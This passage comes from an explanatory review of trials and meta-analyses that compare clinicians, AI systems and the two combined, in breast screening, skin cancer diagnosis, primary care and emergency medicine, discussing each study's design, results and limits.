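Radiologists made every recall decision in the row for AI alone, so the row does not describe an algorithm working alone. If the hospital had recalled everyone the AI flagged, it would have recalled 3,162 women, nearly twice as many as under standard reading. The radiologists in the discussion also knew when a colleague had flagged the same scan. They wouldn't have that help if the AI were the only first reader, so the row may overstate how well that arrangement would work.

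The AI may also have been better than the table suggests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussions led to recall for 4.6% of scans that only the AI had flagged, against 14.2% of those that only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women recalled, 22% had cancer in the first group and 3.4% in the second. More selective recall should give a higher cancer rate among the women recalled, so those two percentages alone are not a fair comparison. But across all the scans in each group, a flag from the AI still led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often as a flag from a radiologist (1.0% against 0.5%). The radiologists dismissed about 1,800 scans that only the AI had flagged, and some of the women scanned may have had cancer.

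The study can't show how each arrangement would affect interval cancers, because every woman had the benefit of all three readings. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with AI, according to an announcement from Lunit published in Imaging Technology News (2024). Lunit makes the software and helped to fund the study.

### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM was larger than both Swedish studies, but its researchers did not assign anyone to use AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. For each scan, the radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI or their usual software. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist passed one of the most suspicious 1.5% as normal, a "safety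 net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to review it.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used AI, and 5.7 when neither did. That is 17.6% more (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists did not choose at random which scans to read with AI. Some used the AI viewer for scans the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. The group read without AI therefore contained disproportionately many suspicious scans. The researchers noticed this during the study and changed their analysis to give more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of readers and the AI's tag.

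The adjustment changed the results a good deal. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. After it, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls. Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a placebo comparison, where there should have been no difference, and found one of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the interval extended about 10 points on either side. MASAI is better evidence that AI caused the improvement, while PRAIM shows a similar improvement across many sites and five makes of machine.

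The safety net may explain much of the gain. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway. More than half of the extra cancers in the adjusted figures were in situ, so PRAIM raises the same worry about needless treatment as MASAI.

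### Scans that no radiologist reads

The German software came out of research on deferral, in which an algorithm refers cases to a clinician when its confidence is low. A more elaborate version can learn from the radiologists' past readings, so that it refers only the scans they tend to read better than the algorithm does.

Eisemann and colleagues report that Leibig and colleagues tested deferral on past scans and found it more accurate than either AI or radiologists alone. PRAIM used later versions of the same software in real screening, but it did not fully test deferral because radiologists still read every scan. The researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the software tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Compared with screening without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower and the detection rate still 16.7% higher.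 In the AI group, the programme would have missed 20 of 1,679 cancers.

Leaving the scans tagged normal unread would have saved radiologists roughly 45% of their reading time. That is smaller than the share of scans they would have skipped, because they spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing AI that clears scans alone. As Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading with an AI strategy in 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. In the AI strategy, scans that Transpara rated as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. This cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to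 5.5%.

Leaving scans unread can't reveal more cancers, so the improvement must have come from the AI's help with the scans that were read. Detection and recalls both rose for ordinary mammograms. Neither changed significantly for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, but the workload still fell by 65.5%.

Every scan went through both strategies, which protected the women from depending on the AI alone and let the researchers see what the AI strategy missed. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by Transpara's maker, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. Ten of the 11 had caught the attention of only one of the two standard readers, so they may have been hard to see. The total of 54 is puzzling because it implies that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers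 than standard reading, while the detection rates imply about 30 more. The company adds that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers this use.

An analysis by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 past Norwegian breast tomosynthesis examinations suggests a similar trade-off (described in Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). Using AI to choose which scans needed further human reading could have cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

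Measuring the effect on interval cancers requires much larger trials. England launched one in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them had AI-supported reading and it reduced interval cancers by 12%, as in MASAI, the 95% confidence interval would run from a reduction of about 22% to a reduction of about 1%. The trial would be just large enough to distinguish such an effect from chance.

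### Skin lesions, where experts still led

Algorithms do not outperform specialists at every kind of image reading. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a *JAMA Dermatology* study in which Anriot and colleagues compared 652 physicians with several AI models on 1,117 cases. Each case included photographs of a skin lesion and some facts about the patient, and the task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories.

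| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older AI model | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, close-up image with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm, close-up image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

PanDerm, the newer AI model, beat physicians with less than three years of experience in dermoscopy, the use of a lighted magnifier to examine skin. It roughly matched those with three to ten years and was slightly but significantly less accurate than the experts. It did worse when it had the additional photographs and patient details. The experts may have been better at using that information, though the study does not establish this.

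PanDerm did better than physicians overall at the simpler task of separating benign from malignant lesions. Its specificity was 94%, against 65% for physicians. But its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 82%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. At that cut-off, a clinic that let the model clear lesions alone would miss about three in ten malignant ones. The expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

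The cases came from a test platform and deliberately included rare and difficult lesions, so these figures don't predict accuracy in an ordinary clinic. The comparison also doesn't show whether experts would have done even better with PanDerm's advice. The model was slightly less accurate than experts, but that matters little for a patient whose only alternative is an inexperienced doctor.

### Why screening suits a division of cases

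Mammography is well suited to dividing cases between an algorithm and radiologists. The image is already complete, so the algorithm can score every scan at little extra cost before a radiologist opens it. Radiologists also read mammograms to answer one main question, so they can leave a scan unopened if the algorithm clears it. A chest X-ray may still need a human reader for other reasons, as in the lung studies by Farzaneh and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues.

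Cancer is also rare among the women screened, so the algorithm can clear a large group with very few mistakes. In MASAI, radiologists found one cancer for every 5,000 scans with a score of 1 to 7. With CoDE-ACS, a score for chest pain, about one in 230 patients below the low cut-off was having a heart attack. A missed heart attack can also kill within days, while the next screening may still find a missed breast cancer in time. Disease is also rare in some groups who have chest X-rays, but not in all. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review of software that clears normal scans, puts the share of abnormal results in preventive chest X-rays at 1% to 20%.

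False alarms are easier to correct in screening because more checks follow the first reading. In Stockholm, discussion between radiologists removed most of the AI's false alarms before any woman heard about them, and a biopsy settled the serious cases. An emergency doctor deciding whether to discharge someone often has no such checks.

Dividing cases between algorithm and clinician saves less work in most other clinical settings, because a clinician must first gather the facts, which is already much of the work. It also saves less in countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, since there is no second reading to remove. A programme there could save much reading only by leaving some scans with no human reader, and that arrangement has the least evidence from trials.

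## Trials in clinics and emergency departments

Clinicians in clinics and emergency departments, unlike those in screening programmes, have to gather the facts as they go, often while other patients wait. Researchers in these settings have mostly studied clinicians advised by an algorithm. Two of the largest studies took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi.

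### Two studies of one tool in Nairobi

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and an internship but are not doctors. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, software that checks an officer's notes during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red warning means the model found a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge the warning before going on, but can still reject the advice. With an earlier version, officers had to ask for advice, and did so in about 60% of visits.

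*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the new version of AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who checked visit records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. Judging by the reported figures, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

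*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm or a safety lapse such as a missed diagnosis. The staff who phoned patients and the physicians who classified the events did not know which officers had the tool.

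Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two results probably differ because the groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without saw 401, while at Pipeline they saw 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics do worse whoever treats them, this imbalance distorts the raw rates, and the adjustment is meant to correct for it. The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

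The officers' notes and plans did improve with AI. Physicians who did not know whether an officer had used AI reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds that the reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Officers with AI also prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, saving about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

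Officers often failed to take good advice. The reviewing physicians judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases in which the officer followed the advice fully, the reviewers would still have considered 521 of the 805 departures from it (65%) unjustified. Most of the departures were therefore probably mistakes, at least in the reviewers' judgment. The trial can't show whether patients would have done better if officers had accepted the advice, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

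### How fewer errors can leave patients no better off

The two studies are compatible because one mainly counted errors in records and the other mainly counted patients who did badly. Neither found a clear difference in how patients fared.

Most errors in primary care have no visible effect within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' figures imply a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, yet only 2% of patients in the trial's control group had a treatment failure. Many had infections that would have cleared up anyway. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI prevented 13% of both harmful and harmless errors, failures would fall from 20 to 17.4 per 1,000 patients. That reduction of 2.6 is well within the trial's range of 13 fewer to 1 more, but Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall to 10 per 1,000. Detecting modest effects on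 serious outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Some of the reduction in errors may also reflect fuller notes rather than changes in care. AI Consult comments on the record and flags missing vital signs, among other things. A clinician who fills in the gap will look more careful to anyone who later reads the record. The largest fall was in history-taking errors, where a fuller note can make the most difference. The size of the improvement also depended on who rated the visits. Visits with the tool had 22% fewer treatment errors when rated by GPT-4.1 and 13% fewer when rated by physicians.

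The trial's prescribing data are less encouraging than the ratings of officers' notes. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, officers with AI gave antibiotics to 76% and officers without it to 79%. The reviewers judged antibiotic use correct about equally often in the two groups. These comparisons involve only 315 patients, so a real improvement could have gone undetected.

The trial may also understate what the tool can do. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which clinicians triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during their study, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. Some officers in the trial's control group had probably used an earlier version at Penda and may have kept what they learned. Penda also audits its clinic staff regularly, so its clinics may have had less room to improve than most. However, the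 trial's follow-up was long enough to catch most harm from a badly treated infection, though not from a missed case of high blood pressure.

### Four judgements of the same care plans

If ratings of notes can mislead, one remedy is to have a physician who has examined the patient do the rating. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) took this approach at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers with diplomas in basic care saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read an LLM's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient without AI, and afterwards rated both of the worker's plans without being told which was which.

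This study compares the clinician alone with the advised clinician, using the same worker and patient each time. No patient received the care in either plan, so the study can't measure health outcomes. The cases were also harder than the workers' usual ones, and the workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

The health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of cases.

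The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. (For the first few weeks, a software fault meant they always saw the original plan first, so these ratings cover only later patients.) The share of plans that left out a necessary drug fell from 38% to 36%, but the number of tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

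Academic physicians who later read the notes of 59 patients were much more impressed. The researchers had chosen these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The table compares how both groups of physicians rated the plans for these patients.

| | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
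| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

Much of the disagreement came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to act on it, and the academic physicians gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risk. But the on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came in with a fever would take blood pressure tablets for years. The size of the disagreement is uncertain because there were only 59 patients, and they were unusual. Still, it suggests that someone who had examined the patients in Nairobi might have been less impressed by the better notes there.

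Laboratory tests provided a fourth assessment, which did not depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. They could then check whether the LLM had led health workers to test the right people.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the condition | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
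| Tested under the original plan | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Tested under the revised plan | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Tested by the on-site physician | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

For malaria, the LLM's advice removed 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The positive test was lost through the health worker's mistake. The LLM's advice was to confirm the result before treating, but the worker deleted the test. For anaemia, the advice added 27 tests, of which only one (4%) was positive, whereas testing everyone with relevant symptoms found anaemia in 11%. The 15 extra tests for urinary infection also found one case. The advice did not clearly change how often the plans included the right treatment for the three conditions.

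The laboratory results also show a weakness in using the on-site physicians as the standard. The physicians missed about nine in ten patients with anaemia and eight in ten with a urinary infection, hardly better than the health workers. They could therefore have rated a revised plan as worse when it correctly added a test. But this can't explain why the LLM's extra tests found so few cases.

### Good and bad suggestions

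The Nigerian study also shows how well the health workers chose among the LLM's suggestions. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the suggestions by whether they would bring the plan closer to the on-site physician's or further from it. The LLM suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

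Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, so they were hardly better than chance at telling the two apart. They did better on prescriptions, where they followed 52% of the helpful suggestions and 35% of the unhelpful ones. For laboratory tests the figures were 48% and 45%, which fits the poor results of the extra tests. A physician's plan is an imperfect guide to what is helpful, especially for tests, so some suggestions counted as unhelpful may have been good.

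Poor information from the health workers explains only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but those about prescriptions barely changed. The LLM still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. The physician's notes may also have been incomplete.

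### A list of diagnoses in Swiss emergency departments

The Swiss trial DDX-BRO tested whether software could help emergency physicians, who have much more training than the health workers in Kenya and Nigeria. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) describes how four emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, a program that lists possible diagnoses based on a patient's main symptoms. Isabel Pro is older than today's LLMs. The researchers chose it because it had been the most accurate program of its kind in a 2016 review.

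The trial included 1,204 adults with fever of unknown origin, abdominal pain, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. These problems have many possible causes, so a longer list of diagnoses seemed likely to help. After taking the history and examining the patient, a junior doctor entered the findings and read the program's suggestions. Study nurses reminded the doctors to use the program, and the doctors used it for 519 of the 559 patients who came during periods when it was available.

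The main outcome was a warning sign of a poor diagnosis within 14 days, meaning death, a changed diagnosis, unscheduled medical care or an unexpected move to intensive care. This occurred in 18% of patients whether or not the software was used, but the result is also consistent with the software lowering the rate to about 14% or raising it to about 23%. Diagnoses changed a little less often with the software (7% against 9%), but patients sought unscheduled care within a week more often (10% against 7%). Because the trial compared so many outcomes, neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

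The outcome was also an imprecise measure of diagnostic error. Other physicians reviewed 50 patients with a warning sign and found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 54%. The rest had presumably come back or had their diagnosis changed for other reasons that diagnostic software could not prevent.

Isabel Pro had improved doctors' lists of diagnoses in an experiment with written cases. Hautz and colleagues think the benefit disappeared because written cases test only reasoning. Doctors in an emergency department can also fail to notice a symptom or lose track of a patient after an interruption, and a list of diagnoses can't correct that. This is plausible, but the trial can't rule out another explanation. In both periods, a senior doctor discussed every case with the junior one before the patient left, so "clinician alone" here meant two clinicians, and the senior doctor may have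 suggested many of the same diagnoses as the software.

### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial, reported in September 2026, found that certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but no more accurate. Kremer, Schlicker, Knitza and colleagues had posted it as a preprint at the end of August. The doctors in the trial diagnosed three short written cases, all of rare rheumatic diseases, and saw no patients. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) nevertheless describes the software as "integrated into real clinical workflows".

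The software, Prof. Valmed, is an LLM-based assistant certified for medical use in the European Union. The researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use it or to work as usual, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot* calls "conventional decision support". The results in the table come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

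| | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis in top three | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 35.0% | 39.2% | 206 |
| Physicians with Prof. Valmed | 33.3% | 49.2% | 94 |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 33.3% | 47.6% | not reported |

ALLIANCE included all three modes, and none was clearly more accurate than the others. The 10-point advantage for advised physicians in the third column could be due to chance. Both groups of physicians started at about 22% accuracy before consulting anything, so looking things up helped, and the software was a quicker way to do it.

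Three cases are far too few to show how accurate the software is in rheumatology. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, so the trial provides little evidence on whether specialists could have corrected its errors. The software may not save as much time in a clinic, where physicians spend most of a consultation talking to the patient. In the Nairobi trial, AI made no practical difference to the length of a visit.

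The physicians also became more confident than their accuracy justified. Those with the software were 57% confident on average but were right a third of the time. Confidence rose in the other group too, but the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance on the software and little sign of under-use. The opposite happened with the red warnings in Nairobi. A physician who has never seen a particular rheumatic disease has little basis for rejecting a suggestion, whereas a clinical officer who treats fevers every day has firm habits.

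### Virtual urgent care in Los Angeles

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing AI alone on real patients. It covers 461 visits in June and July 2024 to a virtual clinic run by the hospital group Cedars-Sinai and the technology company K Health. A patient answers about 25 questions in a chat. K Health's software combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals. The patient then has a video visit with a physician, who makes the decisions. The software is a set of prediction models with rules based partly on medical guidelines, rather than an LLM.

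Experienced physicians rated the software's recommendations and the treating physician's decisions for every visit where the two differed and for a sample of visits where they agreed.

| | AI recommendations | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI and the physician agreed in 56.8% of visits. If they earned the same rating whenever they agreed, the 10-point gap in the first row comes entirely from the other 43.2%, where the AI's recommendation was optimal about 23 percentage points more often. Physicians were rated lower mostly when they skipped tests, departed from guidelines or didn't refer patients for an in-person visit. They did better than the AI when a patient's story changed during the video call, when they could see the problem, such as a burst blood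 vessel in the eye, and when the AI recommended sending a healthy young person to an emergency department.

Nobody knows whether the physicians looked at the AI's advice. It was in the patient's record, but they had to scroll down to find it, and the clinic did not log whether they did. In ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*, Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior researchers, calls this the study's "major uncertainty".

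The study's comparison depends on whether physicians read the AI's advice. If they all did, it compared AI alone with advised clinicians, whose overrides made decisions worse on average. If none did, it compared AI alone with unadvised clinicians and doesn't show how well clinicians decide with AI advice. Probably some read it and some didn't, so the 10-point gap doesn't measure the AI's lead over either advised or unadvised clinicians. People who disagree about care by AI alone have interpreted the gap differently.

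The ratings may also have favoured the AI. K Health funded the study, and its employees helped to extract the data and judge the cases, although researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. The raters could tell which recommendations came from the AI because they were formatted differently. A decision had to follow guidelines to be rated optimal, and the software is partly built on those guidelines. A physician may have had a good reason to depart from them that did not appear in the transcript. The raters did take some reasons for departing from guidelines into account, such as a patient's travel plans.

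The choice of visits also helped the AI. The researchers included only symptoms that the software had previously handled well, such as coughs and urinary problems. They also left out 133 visits, about one in five of those with complete records, in which the software gave no advice because it could not determine with enough confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department. The result is therefore best read as evidence about the cases an algorithm would handle if cases were divided between it and physicians. In those cases, the AI's recommendations were at least competitive with the physicians' decisions, even though the AI made them before the video call. The study did not follow the patients, so it can't show whether either set of recommendations led to better health.

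### Who made the decisions

The table sets out which modes each study compared and who decided the care that patients received.

| Study | Modes compared | Who decided patients' care |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Clinician alone, advised clinician | Clinicians in both groups |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinician alone, advised clinician | Clinical officers in both groups |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Health worker alone, advised health worker | A physician without AI |
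| Hautz and colleagues | Clinician alone, advised clinician | Physicians in both periods |
| ALLIANCE | All three | No patients |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | AI alone, physicians who may have seen its advice | Physicians |

None of these studies let an algorithm decide a patient's care without a clinician able to change the decision, and neither did the MASAI breast screening trial. In a newer trial, according to a listing on the trial directory Syfrah, researchers began randomly assigning telemedicine physicians in February 2026 to work with an AI assistant switched on or off. The trial aims to include 180 physicians, and an expert panel will judge their diagnoses from the notes. The listing describes no group in which the AI works alone.

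Researchers could test AI alone without putting patients at risk by extending the Nigerian design. The LLM would write a complete plan for each patient, and the on-site physician would rate it alongside the health worker's two plans, still without knowing which was which. That would compare all three modes on the same patients, with laboratory tests as a check on the physician. But the LLM would still depend on the health worker's notes, so it would be alone only in making the decision. An AI that also gathers the facts would have to question the patient itself, as K Health's software does, and somebody would have to examine the patient for anything a chat can't reveal.

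## What pooled reviews find

Many of the trials described so far were too small to tell a modest difference from chance. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which gives a more precise average but can't correct faults that the studies share.

### People and AI in 106 experiments

The broadest meta-analysis is the source of the earlier examples of hotel reviews and birds. Its published version, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task.

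The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each difference to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' scores vary. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), or about 6 points on that test. But it did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23, or about 2 points. The table breaks down the second comparison.

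| Experiments | Results | Combination against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | +0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
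| Published in 2023 | 65 | +0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the same pattern could appear even if they were no better at deciding. In 1,000 cases like those in the earlier override example, one party is right 900 times and the other 750. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 10% of those where only they are right. If the AI is the stronger party, people with its advice get 877.5 cases right on average, fewer than the AI alone. If the people are stronger, the same switching rates give 922.5, more than either party alone.

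The improvement after 2021 may have come from later experiments using tasks on which the AI was weaker compared with people, rather than from people learning to work better with AI. Between 2020 and 2022, the combination's result against AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82, while its lead over people alone hardly changed (0.64 and 0.58).

### What the average can't show

The results varied far more than chance would explain. The variance that Vaccaro and colleagues report implies that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2.4 to +1.9, so the average of −0.23 poorly predicts the effect for any particular hospital and algorithm. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and algorithm together beat the better of the two alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%).

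Some of the average loss may arise because the review compares the combination with whichever scored higher in each experiment, people or AI alone. When scores are uncertain, the higher one tends to be partly due to luck. This makes the combination look worse than it is, especially where people and AI were about equally good. A hospital would have to choose between them before seeing the scores. This bias can't explain the gain in experiments where people were better, because it makes that gain look smaller too.

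Hedges' *g* also depends on the length of the test. Some experiments used 15 images and others 500. On a short test, luck spreads participants' scores more widely, so the same gap in accuracy produces a smaller *g*. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. By a rough calculation, a 5-point gap would give a *g* of about 0.4 with 15 images and 0.9 with 500, so the pooled figure can't be converted into a number of extra correct diagnoses.

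Vaccaro and colleagues did not analyse medical experiments separately or say how many there were, so their review offers only indirect clues about whether medicine differs. The average loss was the same for experts as for other participants (−0.23). For tasks with images, which include much more than medical scans, the combination roughly matched the better party (+0.07, interval −0.22 to 0.36). MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the review, lists medical diagnosis among the tasks on which AI alone did best, but gives no figures for it.

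The review is mainly about advised people. Only three experiments, with four results between them, set a division of labour in advance:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on a patient's measurements, and the AI then produced the assessment. Its accuracy was 93%, against 87% without the feedback and 75% for therapists alone. This resembles statistical fusion, because the therapist's judgement was an input and the software made the decision.
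- An AI classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person, and passed the rest to people. This division of cases reached 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

The pooled estimate for the three was +0.22, but its interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87. The finding that combinations do worse on average is therefore weak evidence about fusion or division of cases. It is also weak evidence about today's language models, because the search ended a few months after GPT-4 came out.

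### An update on generative AI

Berger and colleagues linked feedback to greater synergy, but they reanalysed the same 370 results, so their analysis includes no newer systems. In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and adds new studies as they appear. Its AI agents search for papers, select those that qualify and extract the numbers.

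Across 420 papers, people with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the much smaller set of comparisons that included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced this shortfall to 0.20. The two averages come from largely different experiments, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much better AI alone did than people alone.

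The pattern from 2024 appears again with generative AI, in an almost entirely new set of studies. These studies also come from many fields, but *AutoAnalysis* gives no separate estimate for medicine. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which probably leaves out many tests of the newest models.

Synergy was greater in experiments where people and AI divided the work (*p* = 0.031). This is only weak evidence for dividing tasks, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

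The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated work. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. These checks are encouraging but small, and nobody outside the team has yet measured how many suitable papers the agents miss.

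### Reviews of language models in medicine

There is much less medical evidence on clinicians working with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. The studies measured such different things that no pooled estimate in the review's summary uses more than three of them.

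| Outcome with a language model | Studies | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation, relative to clinicians alone | 2 | 1.59 times | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | +4.9 points | +0.7 to +9.1 points |
| Time taken | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.2 to +5.0 minutes |

The interval in the first row is so wide that the estimate is useless. The gain in the second row is statistically significant, but the range predicted for a new study runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Two studies provide almost no information about how much results vary between settings. In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI.

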